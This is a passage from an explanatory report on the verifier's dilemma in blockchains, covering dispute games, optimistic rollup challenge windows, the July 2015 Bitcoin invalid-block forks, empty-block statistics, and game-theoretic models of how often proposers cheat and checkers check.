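| 1 | 536,870,912 | yes | 536,870,912 |
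| 2 | 805,306,368 | no | 268,435,456 |
| 3 | 671,088,640 | yes | 134,217,728 |
| 4 | 738,197,504 | no | 67,108,864 |
| 10 | | | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | | | 1,024 |
| 30 | | | 1 |

After 30 rounds, one step is left. A program twice as long would need only one more round.

In every round of the game, the parties agree on the state at the start of the disputed range and disagree on the state at its end. By the last round, the range is a single step, which the blockchain runs from the agreed starting state to determine whose outcome is right. A proposer who lies can choose where to put the false step but can't avoid having one. A challenger who disputes a correct result loses, because the game leads to a step that the proposer got right.

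The blockchain can run one step without the program's entire memory. The hash that the proposer posts is the root of a Merkle tree, which the proposer builds by hashing the pieces of the memory, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. To prove what a piece contained, the proposer supplies that piece and the neighboring hashes on the way up to the root. By Teutsch and Reitwießner's formula, these proofs take about 4 kilobytes for a program with a gigabyte of memory and 256-bit hashes.

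The parties can also finish in fewer rounds by posting more data in each. If the proposer posts *c* states per round and the program takes *t* steps, the game lasts log *t* / log *c* rounds. With two states per round, the billion-step program needs 30 rounds and about 2 kilobytes of data, not counting the final step. With 32 states, it needs 6 rounds and 6 kilobytes. With 1,024 states, it needs 3 rounds and 98 kilobytes.

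Some computations allow a shorter game. Jain and colleagues give a two-round game for matrix multiplication. Suppose one entry of the product should be 1 × 4 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 32, but the proposer posted 30. The challenger points to that entry and posts the running totals 0, 4, 14 and 32. The proposer must then find a mistake in one of the additions, and loses because there is none. The network checks at most one multiplication and one addition, and never multiplies the matrices itself.

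Each move in a dispute game is a small transaction that miners can check almost instantly, so Teutsch and Reitwießner conclude that the game itself doesn't create a verifier's dilemma for miners. The two parties have much more to do, because they must run the whole program and be able to produce its state at any step. Some programs that are practical to run are too long to dispute.

### Optimistic rollups and the challenge window

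Optimistic rollups apply this idea to whole blockchains. Felten and colleagues at Princeton developed Arbitrum, one of the largest. In their original 2018 design, the proposer splits its claim into two, each covering half as many steps, and the challenger chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until the dispute is about a single step.

Suppose Jordan has 1 ETH on Arbitrum and wants to move it back to Ethereum. Arbitrum's computers process the withdrawal together with thousands of other transactions, and post the data to Ethereum so that anyone can re-execute the transactions. A proposer then posts a hash of the resulting balances and puts down a deposit. Ethereum starts a challenge window of a little over six days without checking the hash itself. If nobody objects in that time, a contract on Ethereum accepts the hash and Jordan can collect the money.

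Suppose the proposer posts a false claim that gives itself everyone's ETH. A validator that re-executes the transactions gets a different hash, posts its own claim with a deposit, and starts a dispute game. If the validator wins, the contract rejects the false claim and the proposer loses its deposit.

Challengers have to put down deposits too, or they could block every result by objecting to it. The size of a deposit has to reflect what a delay is worth. In an example from Teutsch and Reitwießner, a result decides who receives 1,000 ETH, but the proposer's deposit is only 10 ETH. The party about to lose the 1,000 ETH could post a false answer just to delay the payment.

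The challenge window is much longer than re-execution requires. In a dispute game, a party that doesn't respond in time loses, so an attacker could win by keeping the challenger's moves out of Ethereum's blocks. Teutsch and Reitwießner assumed this doesn't happen, because miners can't easily tell what a transaction will do without executing it. Rollups don't rely on that assumption. Their window lasts several days, so an attacker would have to keep the moves out of tens of thousands of blocks in a row. As a result, users like Jordan have to wait about a week for their money, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

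In early versions of Arbitrum, each dispute was between two parties, so an attacker with many deposits could force an honest validator into one dispute after another. If each dispute lasted a week, ten deposits could delay withdrawals for ten weeks. Partly for this reason, only approved validators could take part on Arbitrum's main network.

In February 2025 Arbitrum switched to BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), a new protocol that is open to anyone. In BoLD, a claim commits to the whole sequence of intermediate states as well as the final one. Only one such sequence is correct, so all honest validators defend the same claim, and any of them can make the next move for it. They can defend it against all false claims at the same time, and the delay stays below a fixed limit of about two weeks no matter how many false claims an attacker posts. However, validators need a large deposit to post a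 claim. It was 3,600 ETH at launch, although several parties could pool their money.

### One honest checker

An optimistic rollup stays correct as long as at least one honest party checks every claim and disputes the false ones. This requirement is much weaker than those of the voting systems in the previous section, such as the committee of ten, where six members had to check each block. On a rollup, 999 out of 1,000 validators can be lazy or dishonest, provided the remaining one has the transaction data and enough money for the deposits, and can get its moves onto Ethereum in time.

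Jain and colleagues make this assumption in one version of their protocol. With a single honest challenger, the protocol never accepts a wrong solution, and it returns the prize money to the user if nobody offers a right one. A year later, Teutsch, one of Jain's co-authors, rejected the assumption in a paper with Reitwießner. They argue that in a large public system, a person who loyally contributes computing power without any incentive "most likely does not exist".

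Some participants may have their own reasons to check. An exchange that holds a lot of money on a rollup could lose it to a false claim, so it might run a validator to protect itself. Teutsch and Reitwießner accept that this is good enough for some applications, but object that people may later rely on a result they had no chance to check because they weren't around during the challenge window. Also, if several exchanges hold money on the same rollup, each can leave the checking to the others, like the two validators in the payoff table.

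The dispute game doesn't help with this, because it reduces only the referee's work. Once two parties disagree about the billion-step program, the referee can settle the dispute after 30 rounds by executing a single step. But a validator can't tell from a hash whether the result is correct, so it has to run all billion steps to find out whether there is anything to dispute. If the result is correct, the dispute game pays the validator nothing for that work. The validator can win part of a dishonest proposer's deposit only if it finds an error, and the larger the deposit is, the fewer proposers will risk posting a wrong result.

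## Have real networks been caught not checking?

The Bitcoin split of July 2015 is a well-documented case of miners building on blocks they hadn't checked. It began with BIP66, a minor rule change that tightened the format of the digital signatures in transactions. Miners signalled support by labelling their blocks version 3 instead of version 2. Once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks had the new label, all upgraded miners were supposed to reject version 2 blocks.

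### Six invalid blocks in a row

Bitcoin reached the 95 percent threshold early on 4 July. Soon afterwards BTC Nuggets, a small mining pool that had not upgraded, produced a version 2 block containing 98 transactions. (A mining pool is a group of miners who combine their hardware and share the rewards.) A stray block like this was expected, and the upgraded miners should have discarded it. But miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were building on new blocks without fully checking them. Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists the next five blocks, two from F2Pool, one from AntPool and two more from F2Pool, none of which contained any payments except the miner's own reward.

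The invalid branch grew to six blocks between 02:10 and 03:50 UTC. Half of Bitcoin's computing power finds a block about every 20 minutes, so it would be expected to add five more in those 100 minutes. An hour into the fork, Raystonn (2015) asked the Bitcoin developers' mailing list why so much of the network was breaking the new rule, in *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations*. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, replied six minutes later that nearly half of the computing power seemed to be mining without validation.

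A second fork lasted from 21:50 to 23:40 on 5 July. MegaBigPower produced an invalid block with 255 transactions, and unidentified miners added an empty block and then one with 1,597 transactions. The miner of the last block had probably processed the earlier ones, since it is hard to fill a block without knowing which payments have already gone through. This miner may simply have been running old software that did not enforce the new rule.

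The nine invalid blocks would have paid 25 new bitcoins each. Large miners lost more than $50,000 in income, even though they had announced they would enforce the rule. People running up-to-date Bitcoin software were unaffected, because it rejected the invalid blocks. Lightweight wallets, which rely on miners to check transactions, could show payments as confirmed when they weren't. Their users were told to wait for 30 more blocks than usual, or about five hours. Nobody managed to spend the same coins twice during the first fork.

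### What were the miners saving?

A block has a short header and a list of transactions. The header contains the version number, the hash of the previous block and the solution to the mining puzzle. Peter Todd, another developer, explained in Raystonn's thread that miners often receive the header seconds or tens of seconds before they finish downloading and checking the rest of the block. Miners had therefore modified their software to start mining the next block as soon as the header arrived. Developers call this SPV mining, after the "simplified payment verification" that lightweight wallets use.

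By a rough estimate from Alharby and colleagues' formula, a miner who saves ten seconds on each block earns 1.7 percent more per unit of computing power than a miner who waits, if blocks are ten minutes apart. Todd thought such a gain mattered because mining profit margins were so low.

The invalid block's version number was in its header, so the pools could have rejected it before receiving any transactions. Tier Nolan, who also wrote in the thread, concluded that the real fault was header-checking software that nobody had updated for the new rule. Todd argued more broadly that the pools would have built on any invalid block. Both can be right, because this error would have taken almost no work to catch, but the same software would also have missed a false payment.

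The forks are therefore good evidence that miners will skip checks to save seconds in a race. They are much weaker evidence for the dilemma that Luu and colleagues described, in which miners skip checks to avoid heavy computation. Bitcoin transactions need little computation, and part of the delay came from downloading them.

The pools also didn't go back and check the block once they had time. Nolan considered it reasonable to mine on a header for a short time, since invalid blocks are rare. But he suggested that miners return to the last fully checked block if the new one hadn't passed within 20 to 30 seconds. Alternatively, miners could build on a header only if they had fully checked the block before it. Nolan estimated that this would have stopped the invalid branch after one or two blocks.

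Skipping checks remained profitable despite the loss of a few blocks. F2Pool mined 10,851 blocks in 2015, according to BitMEX Research's *Empty Block Data by Mining Pool*. If half the network skipped checks and saved ten seconds per block, F2Pool's income would rise by about 0.8 percent, or roughly 90 blocks a year. F2Pool lost four blocks in the first fork. Pools continued to skip checks. Later that summer, a message to the developers' list, *Miners are struggling with blocks far smaller than 750KB blocks*, listed empty blocks that AntPool, F2Pool and BTCChina had mined 29 to 73 seconds after the preceding block.

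### Empty blocks as evidence

*Survey on Cryptocurrency Networking* (Dotan, Pignolet and colleagues, 2020) explains that a miner who has seen only the header of the last block works on an empty block to avoid repeating transactions already in the last one. Empty blocks are therefore a visible sign of mining before checking, and several researchers have counted them.

Wang, Chu and Yang (2019), in *Measurement and Analysis of the Bitcoin Networks*, examined 156,695 Bitcoin blocks from February 2016 to January 2019. About 1 percent were empty, but the share was 0.26 percent at ViaBTC, 0.65 percent at F2Pool, 1.31 percent at BTC.com and 1.98 percent at AntPool. BitMEX Research found larger differences for 2015, when 8.2 percent of AntPool's blocks were empty and practically none of Bitfury's were. Since these pools worked on the same blockchain, the gap suggests that only some chose to mine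 on headers.

Hu, Han and Ruan (2026), in *PDoS*, found 278 empty blocks among the 106,422 that Bitcoin miners produced in 2024 and 2025, a rate of 0.26 percent. The last column of the table converts each rate into time. If a miner works on an empty block for *w* seconds after each new block arrives, about *w*/600 of its blocks will be empty.

| Source | Period | Empty Bitcoin blocks | Average seconds spent on an empty block |
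|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX Research | 2015 | 3.1% | 19 |
| BitMEX Research | 2016 | 1.8% | 11 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2016–2019 | 1.01% | 6 |
| Hu and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 0.26% | 1.6 |

These averages probably hide a lot of variation. Wang and colleagues found that empty blocks appeared about a minute after the preceding block, compared with 9.6 minutes for other blocks. If every miner had worked on an empty block for just the first six seconds of each round, all the empty blocks would have appeared within that time. So miners must have switched to full blocks almost immediately in most cases and taken much longer in a few. Empty blocks come quickly because miners work on them only at the start of each round. Wang and colleagues instead take the one-minute interval to mean that empty blocks are cheaper to mine, but a guess at the puzzle has the same chance of success whatever the block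 contains.

Finance Magnates' *Spy Mining* reports that F2Pool mined 100 empty Ethereum blocks in 24 hours around 2 October 2018, or 1.7 percent of all blocks on the network. With 12.5 percent of the computing power, F2Pool would have mined about 735 blocks that day, so nearly one in seven of its blocks was empty. Dotan and colleagues also cite F2Pool as a case of mining without validation. *Impact of Geo-distribution and Mining Pools on Blockchains* (2020), a measurement study of Ethereum, calls for a way to end empty blocks because they reduce the number of transactions the network can process.

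An empty block can also come from a miner who did check the previous one. After checking, the miner still has to choose and assemble transactions for the next block. Bitcoin Magazine's *Why do some bitcoin mining pools mine empty blocks* attributes much of a decline in empty blocks to Bitcoin Core 0.12, a software release that shortened this step. There may also be no transactions waiting, or their fees may be too low for a miner to bother including them.

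Counting empty blocks can also miss miners who skip checks. A miner who has downloaded the last block's transactions but hasn't checked them can still fill the next block with other transactions. A pool can include its own internal payments, which it knows won't conflict with anything. And miners who start early find a block in those first seconds only occasionally, so most early starts don't add an empty block to the count.

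Blocks also began to travel faster, so the fall from 3.1 percent to 0.26 percent doesn't show that miners became more conscientious. Under Compact Blocks, for example, nodes send short identifiers for transactions that the receiver probably already has. With faster delivery, miners save less time by starting on the next block early. An empty block also doesn't show whether its miner checked the previous block a few seconds later, which the pools failed to do in July 2015.

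### Double-spending with a decoy

The invalid blocks of July 2015 were accidents, but an attacker could produce such blocks on purpose to spend the same coins twice. The attacker pays a merchant, waits until the merchant considers the payment final, and then publishes a longer chain in which those coins went elsewhere. An attacker with less than half of the computing power normally risks falling too far behind the public chain to succeed.

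*Leveraging the Verifier's Dilemma to Double Spend in Bitcoin* (Cao, Decouchant and Yu, 2023) describes how an attacker can improve the odds of a double-spend with two private chains. The attacker prepares the double-spend on one and uses the other as a decoy. When the attacker finds a block that extends the public chain, it publishes the header and withholds the transactions. Miners who build on headers switch to the new block because it makes the longest chain, while miners who check transactions first stay where they are. The attacker then puts all its mining power into the chain that reverses the payment, while the miners on the decoy waste their work on a block that nobody can ever validate.

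If the attacker has 30 percent of the computing power and miners who build on headers have 50 percent, only the remaining 20 percent extend the public chain while the decoy is working, so the attacker can add blocks faster than they can. In simulations, an attacker of this size always succeeded. An attacker with 20 percent could slow the public chain by 69 percent through the decoy alone. By comparison, selfish mining, in which a miner keeps its blocks secret for a while to waste its rivals' work, would slow the chain by 15 percent.

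These figures depend on half of the network continuing to build on headers whose transactions never arrive. That is close to the share in July 2015, but a miner who followed Nolan's rule would leave the decoy after 30 seconds. Cao and colleagues also simulated more cautious miners, who build on a header only if they have all the blocks before it. The attack was weaker against them but still did better than earlier attacks. Hu and colleagues studied a related attack with withheld transactions and proved that building on the attacker's headers always pays less than normal mining, so they expect rational miners to stop once they notice the losses.

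### What if honest miners check late?

Zhou, Xiao and Qin (2026), in *Security Limits of Mining Before Validation in Nakamoto Consensus*, assume that the transactions do arrive and that every honest miner finishes checking them within τ (tau) seconds. Until then, honest miners build on the new block. If it turns out to be invalid, they discard it and everything they built on it, so one invalid block can waste up to τ seconds of honest mining.

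The attack becomes dangerous when the attacker finds more than one block every τ seconds on average. The attacker can publish an invalid block, let honest miners work on it, and mine another to release as soon as they reject the first. With enough spare blocks, it can keep honest miners occupied indefinitely while using a small part of its mining power to build a private chain that omits a chosen payment. The private chain eventually overtakes the valid one, no matter how many blocks had confirmed the payment.

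If blocks appear every *b* seconds on average, an attacker with a share β (beta) of the computing power finds β × τ / *b* blocks in τ seconds. The attack therefore works when

β > *b* / τ

Zhou and his co-authors also prove that the network is safe if β is below both this limit and the usual one, which is close to one half when blocks travel quickly.

In the earlier example of heavy transactions, blocks appeared every 12 seconds and took a minute to check. The limit would then be 12/60, so an attacker would need just over 20 percent of the computing power instead of nearly 50. Bitcoin's blocks are ten minutes apart, so its limit falls below one half only if checking a block takes more than 20 minutes. If a check takes ten seconds, an attacker with 30 percent of the power could waste at most 0.5 percent of honest miners' time, even if it made all its own blocks invalid and gave up all its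 rewards.

The model makes the pessimistic assumption that the attacker decides how long each check takes, up to τ, though it also assumes, optimistically, that honest miners always finish checking. In July 2015, the pools built on an invalid branch for 100 minutes, so their τ was far longer than downloading or calculation would explain.

### Who is watching the rollups?

Nothing comparable to July 2015 seems to have happened on the large optimistic rollups, although they hold far more money than the miners lost. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) puts the total on Arbitrum, Base and OP Mainnet at over $30 billion in February 2025.

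All three now let outsiders dispute results, as Arbitrum has done since it switched to BoLD. On OP Mainnet, anyone can post a result with a deposit of 0.08 ETH, and anyone can challenge it. Deposits grow with each move, so a dispute narrowed to a single step can require 691 ETH, according to the *OP Mainnet* page on L2BEAT, a site that monitors rollups. According to Base's documentation, anyone with access to the transaction data and a service that generates validity proofs can run a challenger.

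These rules determine who may check, but no blockchain records how many validators are watching, because those who only watch don't have to register or put down a deposit. The teams behind the rollups evidently do some of the checking themselves. Base's documentation mentions that the company may run its own challenger. When Arbitrum opened its system, a proposal on Goverland, a site for following votes in blockchain organisations, named the Arbitrum Foundation as the first active validator. The proposal also offered an active proposer a fee equal to what an Ethereum validator would earn in a year on the same deposit, but that fee pays for posting results, not for checking those of others.

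In *One Node, Two Roles*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) see the lack of pay for checking in rollups as a form of the verifier's dilemma. They work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, and consider validating too expensive and demanding for most people.

### An empty record of disputes

Nobody seems to have published a full count of disputes on the three networks, but serious ones appear to be rare. In an online discussion of Optimism's protocol, *in case of no defender occur... what will happen next?*, one participant calls disputes that reach the final step on the main network "extremely rare" but gives no number. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays a dispute from a test network, where no real money was at stake.

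A lack of challenges doesn't show that validators are checking, because the blockchain looks the same either way as long as all the posted results are correct. According to Optimism, its challenger software compares each posted result with that of a trusted node and takes no action if they match. A validator who has switched off the computer also takes no action.

Even a long record without false results is weak evidence of checking if false results are unlikely to begin with. Arbitrum's *BoLD economics of disputes* explains that validators check and may post results about once an hour. At that rate, there would be roughly 16,000 results between February 2025 and early December 2026. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being false, there would be a 98 percent chance that all were correct even if nobody had checked any of them.

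A rollup can also have no disputes on record when a dispute would be impossible to win. L2BEAT describes one rollup whose dispute game relied on a program older than the chain's current rules, so it could not settle any dispute correctly. In 2026, L2BEAT also reported that the dispute game at Phala, a smaller rollup, would crash because its program did not recognise the chain. Both faults came to light when someone examined the software. Validators who never needed to dispute anything might not have noticed them.

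The absence of any known theft through a false result on OP Mainnet is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that potential thieves expect someone to be checking. A thief could post a false result for 0.08 ETH and hope that nobody challenged it. If the theft would bring in 8,000 ETH, trying would be worthwhile at any success rate above one in 100,000. But other safeguards may also deter thieves. L2BEAT notes that a group called the Security Council can stop withdrawals, and that together with the Optimism Foundation it can replace the contracts immediately. Thieves could therefore be holding back because they expect these groups to intervene, regardless of how many independent validators re-execute the transactions.

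## Why is a reward for catching errors not enough?

A validator earns a share of a dishonest proposer's deposit only when there is an error to find. If validators check every result, a rational proposer stops cheating. Checking then earns nothing, so rational validators stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again.

### A theorem about yes-or-no reports

In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou formalize this circular argument as a theorem. They prove that a payment scheme has no pure-strategy equilibrium in which the proposer and the checkers all behave honestly if it meets three conditions: checkers report only "success" or "fail", an honest check of a correct result always ends in "success", and checking costs something.

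Suppose there were an equilibrium in which the proposer and all the checkers are honest. Each checker would do the work and report "success". A checker that skipped the work and reported "success" anyway would receive the same payment, because all the reports would be unchanged, and it would save the cost of checking. Honest checking is therefore not its best choice, so no such equilibrium exists.

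A larger reward for catching errors doesn't change this, because an honest proposer makes none. Nor does a larger fine for approving a false result, because the lazy checker approves only correct ones. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the same theorem for a model in which users may audit a verdict later and punish the checker. An audit doesn't help either, because the lazy checker's report is right.

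The theorem does not rule out mixed equilibria, and it assumes a proposer who responds to incentives. In the committee that Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues studied, some members kept checking because the Byzantine proposers cheated regardless of incentives, so there was always cheating to find. A designer can also try to break one of the three conditions, for instance by planting errors or by requiring a report that nobody can produce without checking.

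Zhao and colleagues also prove that any fixed reward becomes too small once cheating is rare enough. Suppose catching an error pays $1,000 more than approving a result, and even the smallest check costs $1. If fewer than one result in 1,000 is false, a checker earns the most by checking nothing. Doubling the reward only lowers this threshold to one in 2,000.

The paper applies its analysis to the training of machine-learning models, which a verifier checks by repeating randomly chosen stages. In its numerical example, a verifier is supposed to repeat 50 stages and expects to earn twice what doing so honestly costs. If every trainer is honest, the verifier earns most by repeating none. If many trainers fake a tenth of the stages, the verifier stops after 20 to 30, because checking 30 random stages already catches such a trainer about 96 percent of the time.

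### How often do the two sides cheat and check?

Mamageishvili and Felten, both then at Offchain Labs, work out the mixed equilibrium in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023). The proposer decides when to lie, so the share of false results isn't fixed as it was in the earlier game between two validators.

In this game, *C* is the cost of checking one result, and *R* is the proposer's deposit, which the checker wins by exposing a false result. *L* is what the checker loses if a false result gets through, such as its own deposit. *U* is what the proposer gains in that case, which could be everything held on the rollup. The checker's payoff comes first in each cell.

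| | Result is false | Result is true |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker checks** | *R* − *C*, −*R* | −*C*, 0 |
| **Checker skips** | −*L*, *U* | 0, 0 |

No cell is stable, because in each one either the proposer or the checker would do better by switching. The proposer prefers to be honest if the checker always checks, and to cheat if the checker always skips. The checker prefers to skip if the proposer is always honest, and to check if the proposer always cheats, provided that *C* is less than *R* + *L*.

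In the mixed equilibrium, the proposer posts a false result with probability *p* and the checker checks with probability *q*. The checker expects *pR* − *C* from checking and −*pL* from skipping. It is indifferent when these are equal, which gives

*p* = *C* / (*R* + *L*)

The proposer expects 0 from honesty and *U*(1 − *q*) − *Rq* from cheating. These are equal when

*q* = *U* / (*R* + *U*)

An error gets through when the proposer cheats and the checker skips, which happens with probability

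*p*(1 − *q*) = *CR* / ((*R* + *L*)(*R* + *U*))

Mamageishvili and Felten assume that a check costs $1, the proposer deposits $1 million, the checker deposits $100,000 and $1 billion is at risk. The proposer then cheats on one result in 1.1 million and the checker checks 99.9 percent of results, so an error gets through about once in 1.1 billion results. At one result per hour, the proposer would try to cheat about once in 125 years and succeed about once in 126,000 years.

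A single failure costs $1 billion, so even at those odds the expected loss is 91 cents per result, nearly as much as a check costs.

The checker doesn't make money either. A check costs $1 and brings in an average of 91 cents, so checking loses an average of 9 cents per result. Skipping the check loses the same amount on average, because the checker occasionally loses its deposit. A checker that cared only about money would do better not to take part, even before counting the interest it could have earned on the deposit.

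### A bigger deposit means less checking

According to the formula for *q*, a larger *R* raises the checker's reward but makes the checker check less often, because *R* is also the proposer's penalty. A larger reward would make checking more attractive if the proposer kept cheating at the same rate, but the larger penalty means that less checking is enough to deter the proposer. In equilibrium, both cheating and checking become rarer.

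The table shows what happens when only the proposer's deposit changes.

| Proposer's deposit | Share of results that are false | Share of results left unchecked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 2.0 billion |
| $1 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| $10 million | 1 in 10.1 million | 1 in 101 | 1 in 1.0 billion |
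| $100 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2.0 billion |

The deposit grows ten-thousandfold from top to bottom, but the failure rate never changes by more than a factor of two. The failure rate is highest when the deposit *R* equals the square root of *UL*, which is $10 million here. *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators*, a summary of the paper on Arbitrum's research forum, lists a larger proposer's deposit among the ways to make failure less likely. By the paper's formula, a larger deposit does this only above $10 million, and raising it from $1 million to $10 million makes failure slightly more likely.

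A large deposit also reduces delays by making false results rarer. A false result causes a dispute and a delay even if the checker catches it, and Mamageishvili and Felten suggest that a delay might cost users 1 percent of the value at risk. With a deposit of $1 million, delays then cost an average of $9 per result, ten times as much as thefts. With a deposit of $10 million, they cost about $1. If the proposer had no deposit, it could post false results for free. The checker would check every result, since a check costs less than the penalty for missing an error, and no theft would succeed, but users would face repeated disputes.

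A cheaper check or a larger penalty for the checker makes cheating rarer but doesn't change how often the checker checks. When more value is at risk, the proposer has more to gain from cheating, so the checker has to check more often to keep the proposer indifferent between cheating and being honest. With $10 billion at risk instead of $1 billion, an error gets through only once in 11 billion results, but each failure costs ten times as much, so the expected loss is still 91 cents per result.

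### Why twelve checkers can be worse than one

Mamageishvili and Felten then let several validators check the same result. The validators all decide at the same time whether to check, and those who find an error split the proposer's deposit equally. If nobody checks a false result, every validator loses its own deposit.

The proposer's payoffs from cheating are the same as before, so the chance that at least one validator checks must still be 99.9 percent. With twelve validators, each one checks 44 percent of the time, and about five check any given result. Those who find an error share the reward, so a validator who checks a false result expects about $190,000 instead of the full $1 million. Results therefore have to be false more often before a $1 check is worthwhile, and the proposer cheats more in equilibrium.

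| Number of validators | How often each one checks | False results per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 68% | 4.1 |
| 12 | 44% | 5.3 |

These figures assume that a validator who skips a false result pays nothing if somebody else catches it. If it loses its whole $100,000 deposit instead, twelve validators face about 3.4 false results per million. The paper's worked example uses this second assumption but mistakenly gives the probability of failure as 3.445 × 10⁻⁶, which is the chance that the proposer cheats and somebody catches it. A failure also requires that nobody checks, which happens once in 1,001 cases, so the paper's own formulas give about 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, a thousandth of the published figure. That is still almost four times the failure rate with a single checker.

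In the earlier game, the share of false results was fixed, and adding validators made it more likely that nobody checked. Here, adding validators leaves that chance unchanged, but the proposer cheats more often. Even with an unlimited number of validators, though, only about 6.9 results per million would be false.

Several validators are still useful if some of them may go offline. If two of the twelve drop out without anyone noticing, the chance that nobody checks roughly triples, from one in 1,001 to one in 316. If the network relies on a single checker and it goes offline, every false result gets through.

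### Two other models of the same problem

In *On the Incentive Compatibility of Optimistic Blockchain Mechanisms*, Li assumes that a proposer caught cheating keeps the gain but pays a larger penalty. This assumption suits systems where the damage happens before the punishment, but it suits rollups less well because a rollup's contract rejects a false result once a challenger has won the dispute.

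Li also treats the reward and the penalty as separate numbers. The proposer cheats with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the reward, and the checker checks with a probability equal to the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. Suppose a check costs 1, the reward is 50, the gain is 80 and the penalty is 100. The proposer then cheats 2 percent of the time, the checker checks 80 percent of the time, and 0.4 percent of results are errors that get through. Doubling the reward to 100 would halve the cheating and leave the checking unchanged. So the larger penalty, not the larger reward, makes checking rarer in Mamageishvili and Felten's game. The reward can't grow without limit, though, because it has to come out of the penalty unless somebody else adds money.

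When there are many challengers and *L* is zero, Li's formula for the number of attacks matches Mamageishvili and Felten's. Li also describes an equilibrium with so many challengers that none monitors and every attacker attacks. This can't be stable under Li's payoffs, because a challenger who monitored alone would collect the rewards for all the attacks, and even one reward is worth more than the cost of monitoring.

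*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) adds the option of challenging a result without checking it. A successful challenger gets half of the proposer's deposit, and the protocol destroys the other half so that proposers who challenge their own results still lose money. A challenger who disputes a correct result loses its own deposit. *Games in Public Announcement* (Liu and Zeng, 2024) calls a validator who challenges without checking a "chance-taker".

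If checking is free, Landis finds the equilibrium a designer would want, in which the proposer is honest and nobody has to challenge. Even a small checking cost eliminates this equilibrium. In Landis's example, both deposits are 24, a check costs 1 and a successful theft brings in 576. Landis concludes that the proposer might be honest only 70 percent of the time, while the validator skips the check one time in five and usually challenges anyway when it skips.

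But that outcome is not an equilibrium. Landis chose the numbers to make the validator's total payoff zero, not to make each of its options pay the same. With 30 percent of results false, a check would earn 2.6 on average and a blind challenge would lose 13, so the validator would always check. When each side plays its best response, the proposer cheats on one result in 12, the validator checks 24 out of 25, and nobody challenges blindly. As a result, one result in 300 is false and goes undetected. Blind challenges would pay only if the challenger's deposit were below about 1.1, roughly the cost of a check.

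Landis's main conclusion still holds after the correction, because some cheating succeeds. Landis also considers having a smart contract check results at random instead of relying on validators. To deter the proposer in this example, the contract would have to check more than 24 of every 25 results, so random checking would save very little work.

| | Mamageishvili and Felten | Li | Landis |
|---|---|---|---|
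| **A proposer who is caught** | loses the deposit and gains nothing | keeps the gain but pays a larger penalty | loses the deposit and gains nothing |
| **Reward for the checker** | the whole deposit | up to the whole penalty | half the deposit |
| **A checker who misses an error** | loses its own deposit | loses nothing | loses nothing |
| **Challenging without checking** | not an option | not an option | allowed |

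In all three models, the proposer cheats with a probability equal to the cost of a check divided by the difference between the checker's payoffs for catching an error and for missing it. That probability is zero only if checking is free.

### Won't somebody check anyway?

Some people have reasons other than rewards to check for errors. Landis points out that frequent users may want to protect their own transactions, and traders and applications may run a node because they need its data. Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their model, because some validators are altruistic and others care about their reputation.

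Li adds self-interest to the model by assuming that a successful attack harms the checker. The proposer then cheats with probability cost/(reward + harm), which is smaller but still positive. Suppose the only checker in Mamageishvili and Felten's example is an exchange with $50 million on the rollup. The proposer then cheats on one result in 51 million, and one result in 51 billion is an error that gets through. At one result per hour, that is about one undetected error every 5.8 million years. A checker with a lot to lose therefore gives more protection than any of the deposits in the table above.

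Much of this protection disappears if a second exchange has just as much at stake, because each exchange can leave the checking to the other. According to the formula for several validators, the proposer then cheats on one result in 2.1 million, about 24 times as often as with one exchange. Liu and Zeng also find free-riding in every equilibrium of their model with several validators.

A stronger answer is to rely on people who would run a node anyway, because checking costs them almost nothing extra. If even one of them reliably checks every result and is ready to dispute a false one, cheating is never profitable. Li objects that users would then be trusting particular parties, which an open network should avoid. Users also can't tell whether anyone is checking.

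Outsiders who could step in when the regular validators fail have little financial reason to do so. Mamageishvili and Felten consider a "silent" validator, who puts down no deposit but can challenge a wrong result that the active validator has missed. With one validator of each kind, the silent one would collect both deposits, worth $1.1 million, but would get the chance only once in 1.1 billion results. The expected reward is a tenth of a cent per result and a check costs $1, so the silent validator never checks.

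Altruists will check results without a financial reason, but their presence changes what everyone else does. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, by Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, adapts the Nash equilibrium to groups that mix Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants, and applies it to the verifier's dilemma. Suppose a volunteer joins Mamageishvili and Felten's game, checks a random 90 percent of results, and splits the reward whenever the paid checker finds the same error. The paid checker then checks slightly less often, so the chance that somebody checks stays at 99.9 percent. It also earns less per error, so the proposer can cheat more often, and errors get through about twice as often as without the volunteer. A volunteer who checked more than 99.9 percent of results would deter all cheating, but the paid checker would then stop checking, and the rollup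 would depend entirely on the volunteer.

Altruism also gets more expensive as a network grows. A volunteer who checks one result per hour at $1 each spends about $8,800 a year. If each result took a hundred times as much work to check, the yearly cost would be about $880,000. *Optimistic Rollup is not secure enough than you think*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, includes the view that rollups can rely on altruism up to a few hundred transactions per second, but need more explicit reasoning about incentives above that.

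Li grants that optimistic systems have seemed to work so far, but argues that they rely on trust. According to its documentation, Arbitrum assumed that at least one active validator was well-behaved. The documentation of Prysm, an Ethereum client program, described running software that catches rule-breaking validators as "meant to be an altruistic action". Li expects this trust to hold only up to a certain amount of money, because the temptation to cheat grows with the value at stake. In Mamageishvili and Felten's game, more value also leads to more checking, but only because the checker responds to the proposer's temptation. Volunteers acting out of goodwill may not check more when the stakes rise, so Li's concern applies most to networks that depend on them.

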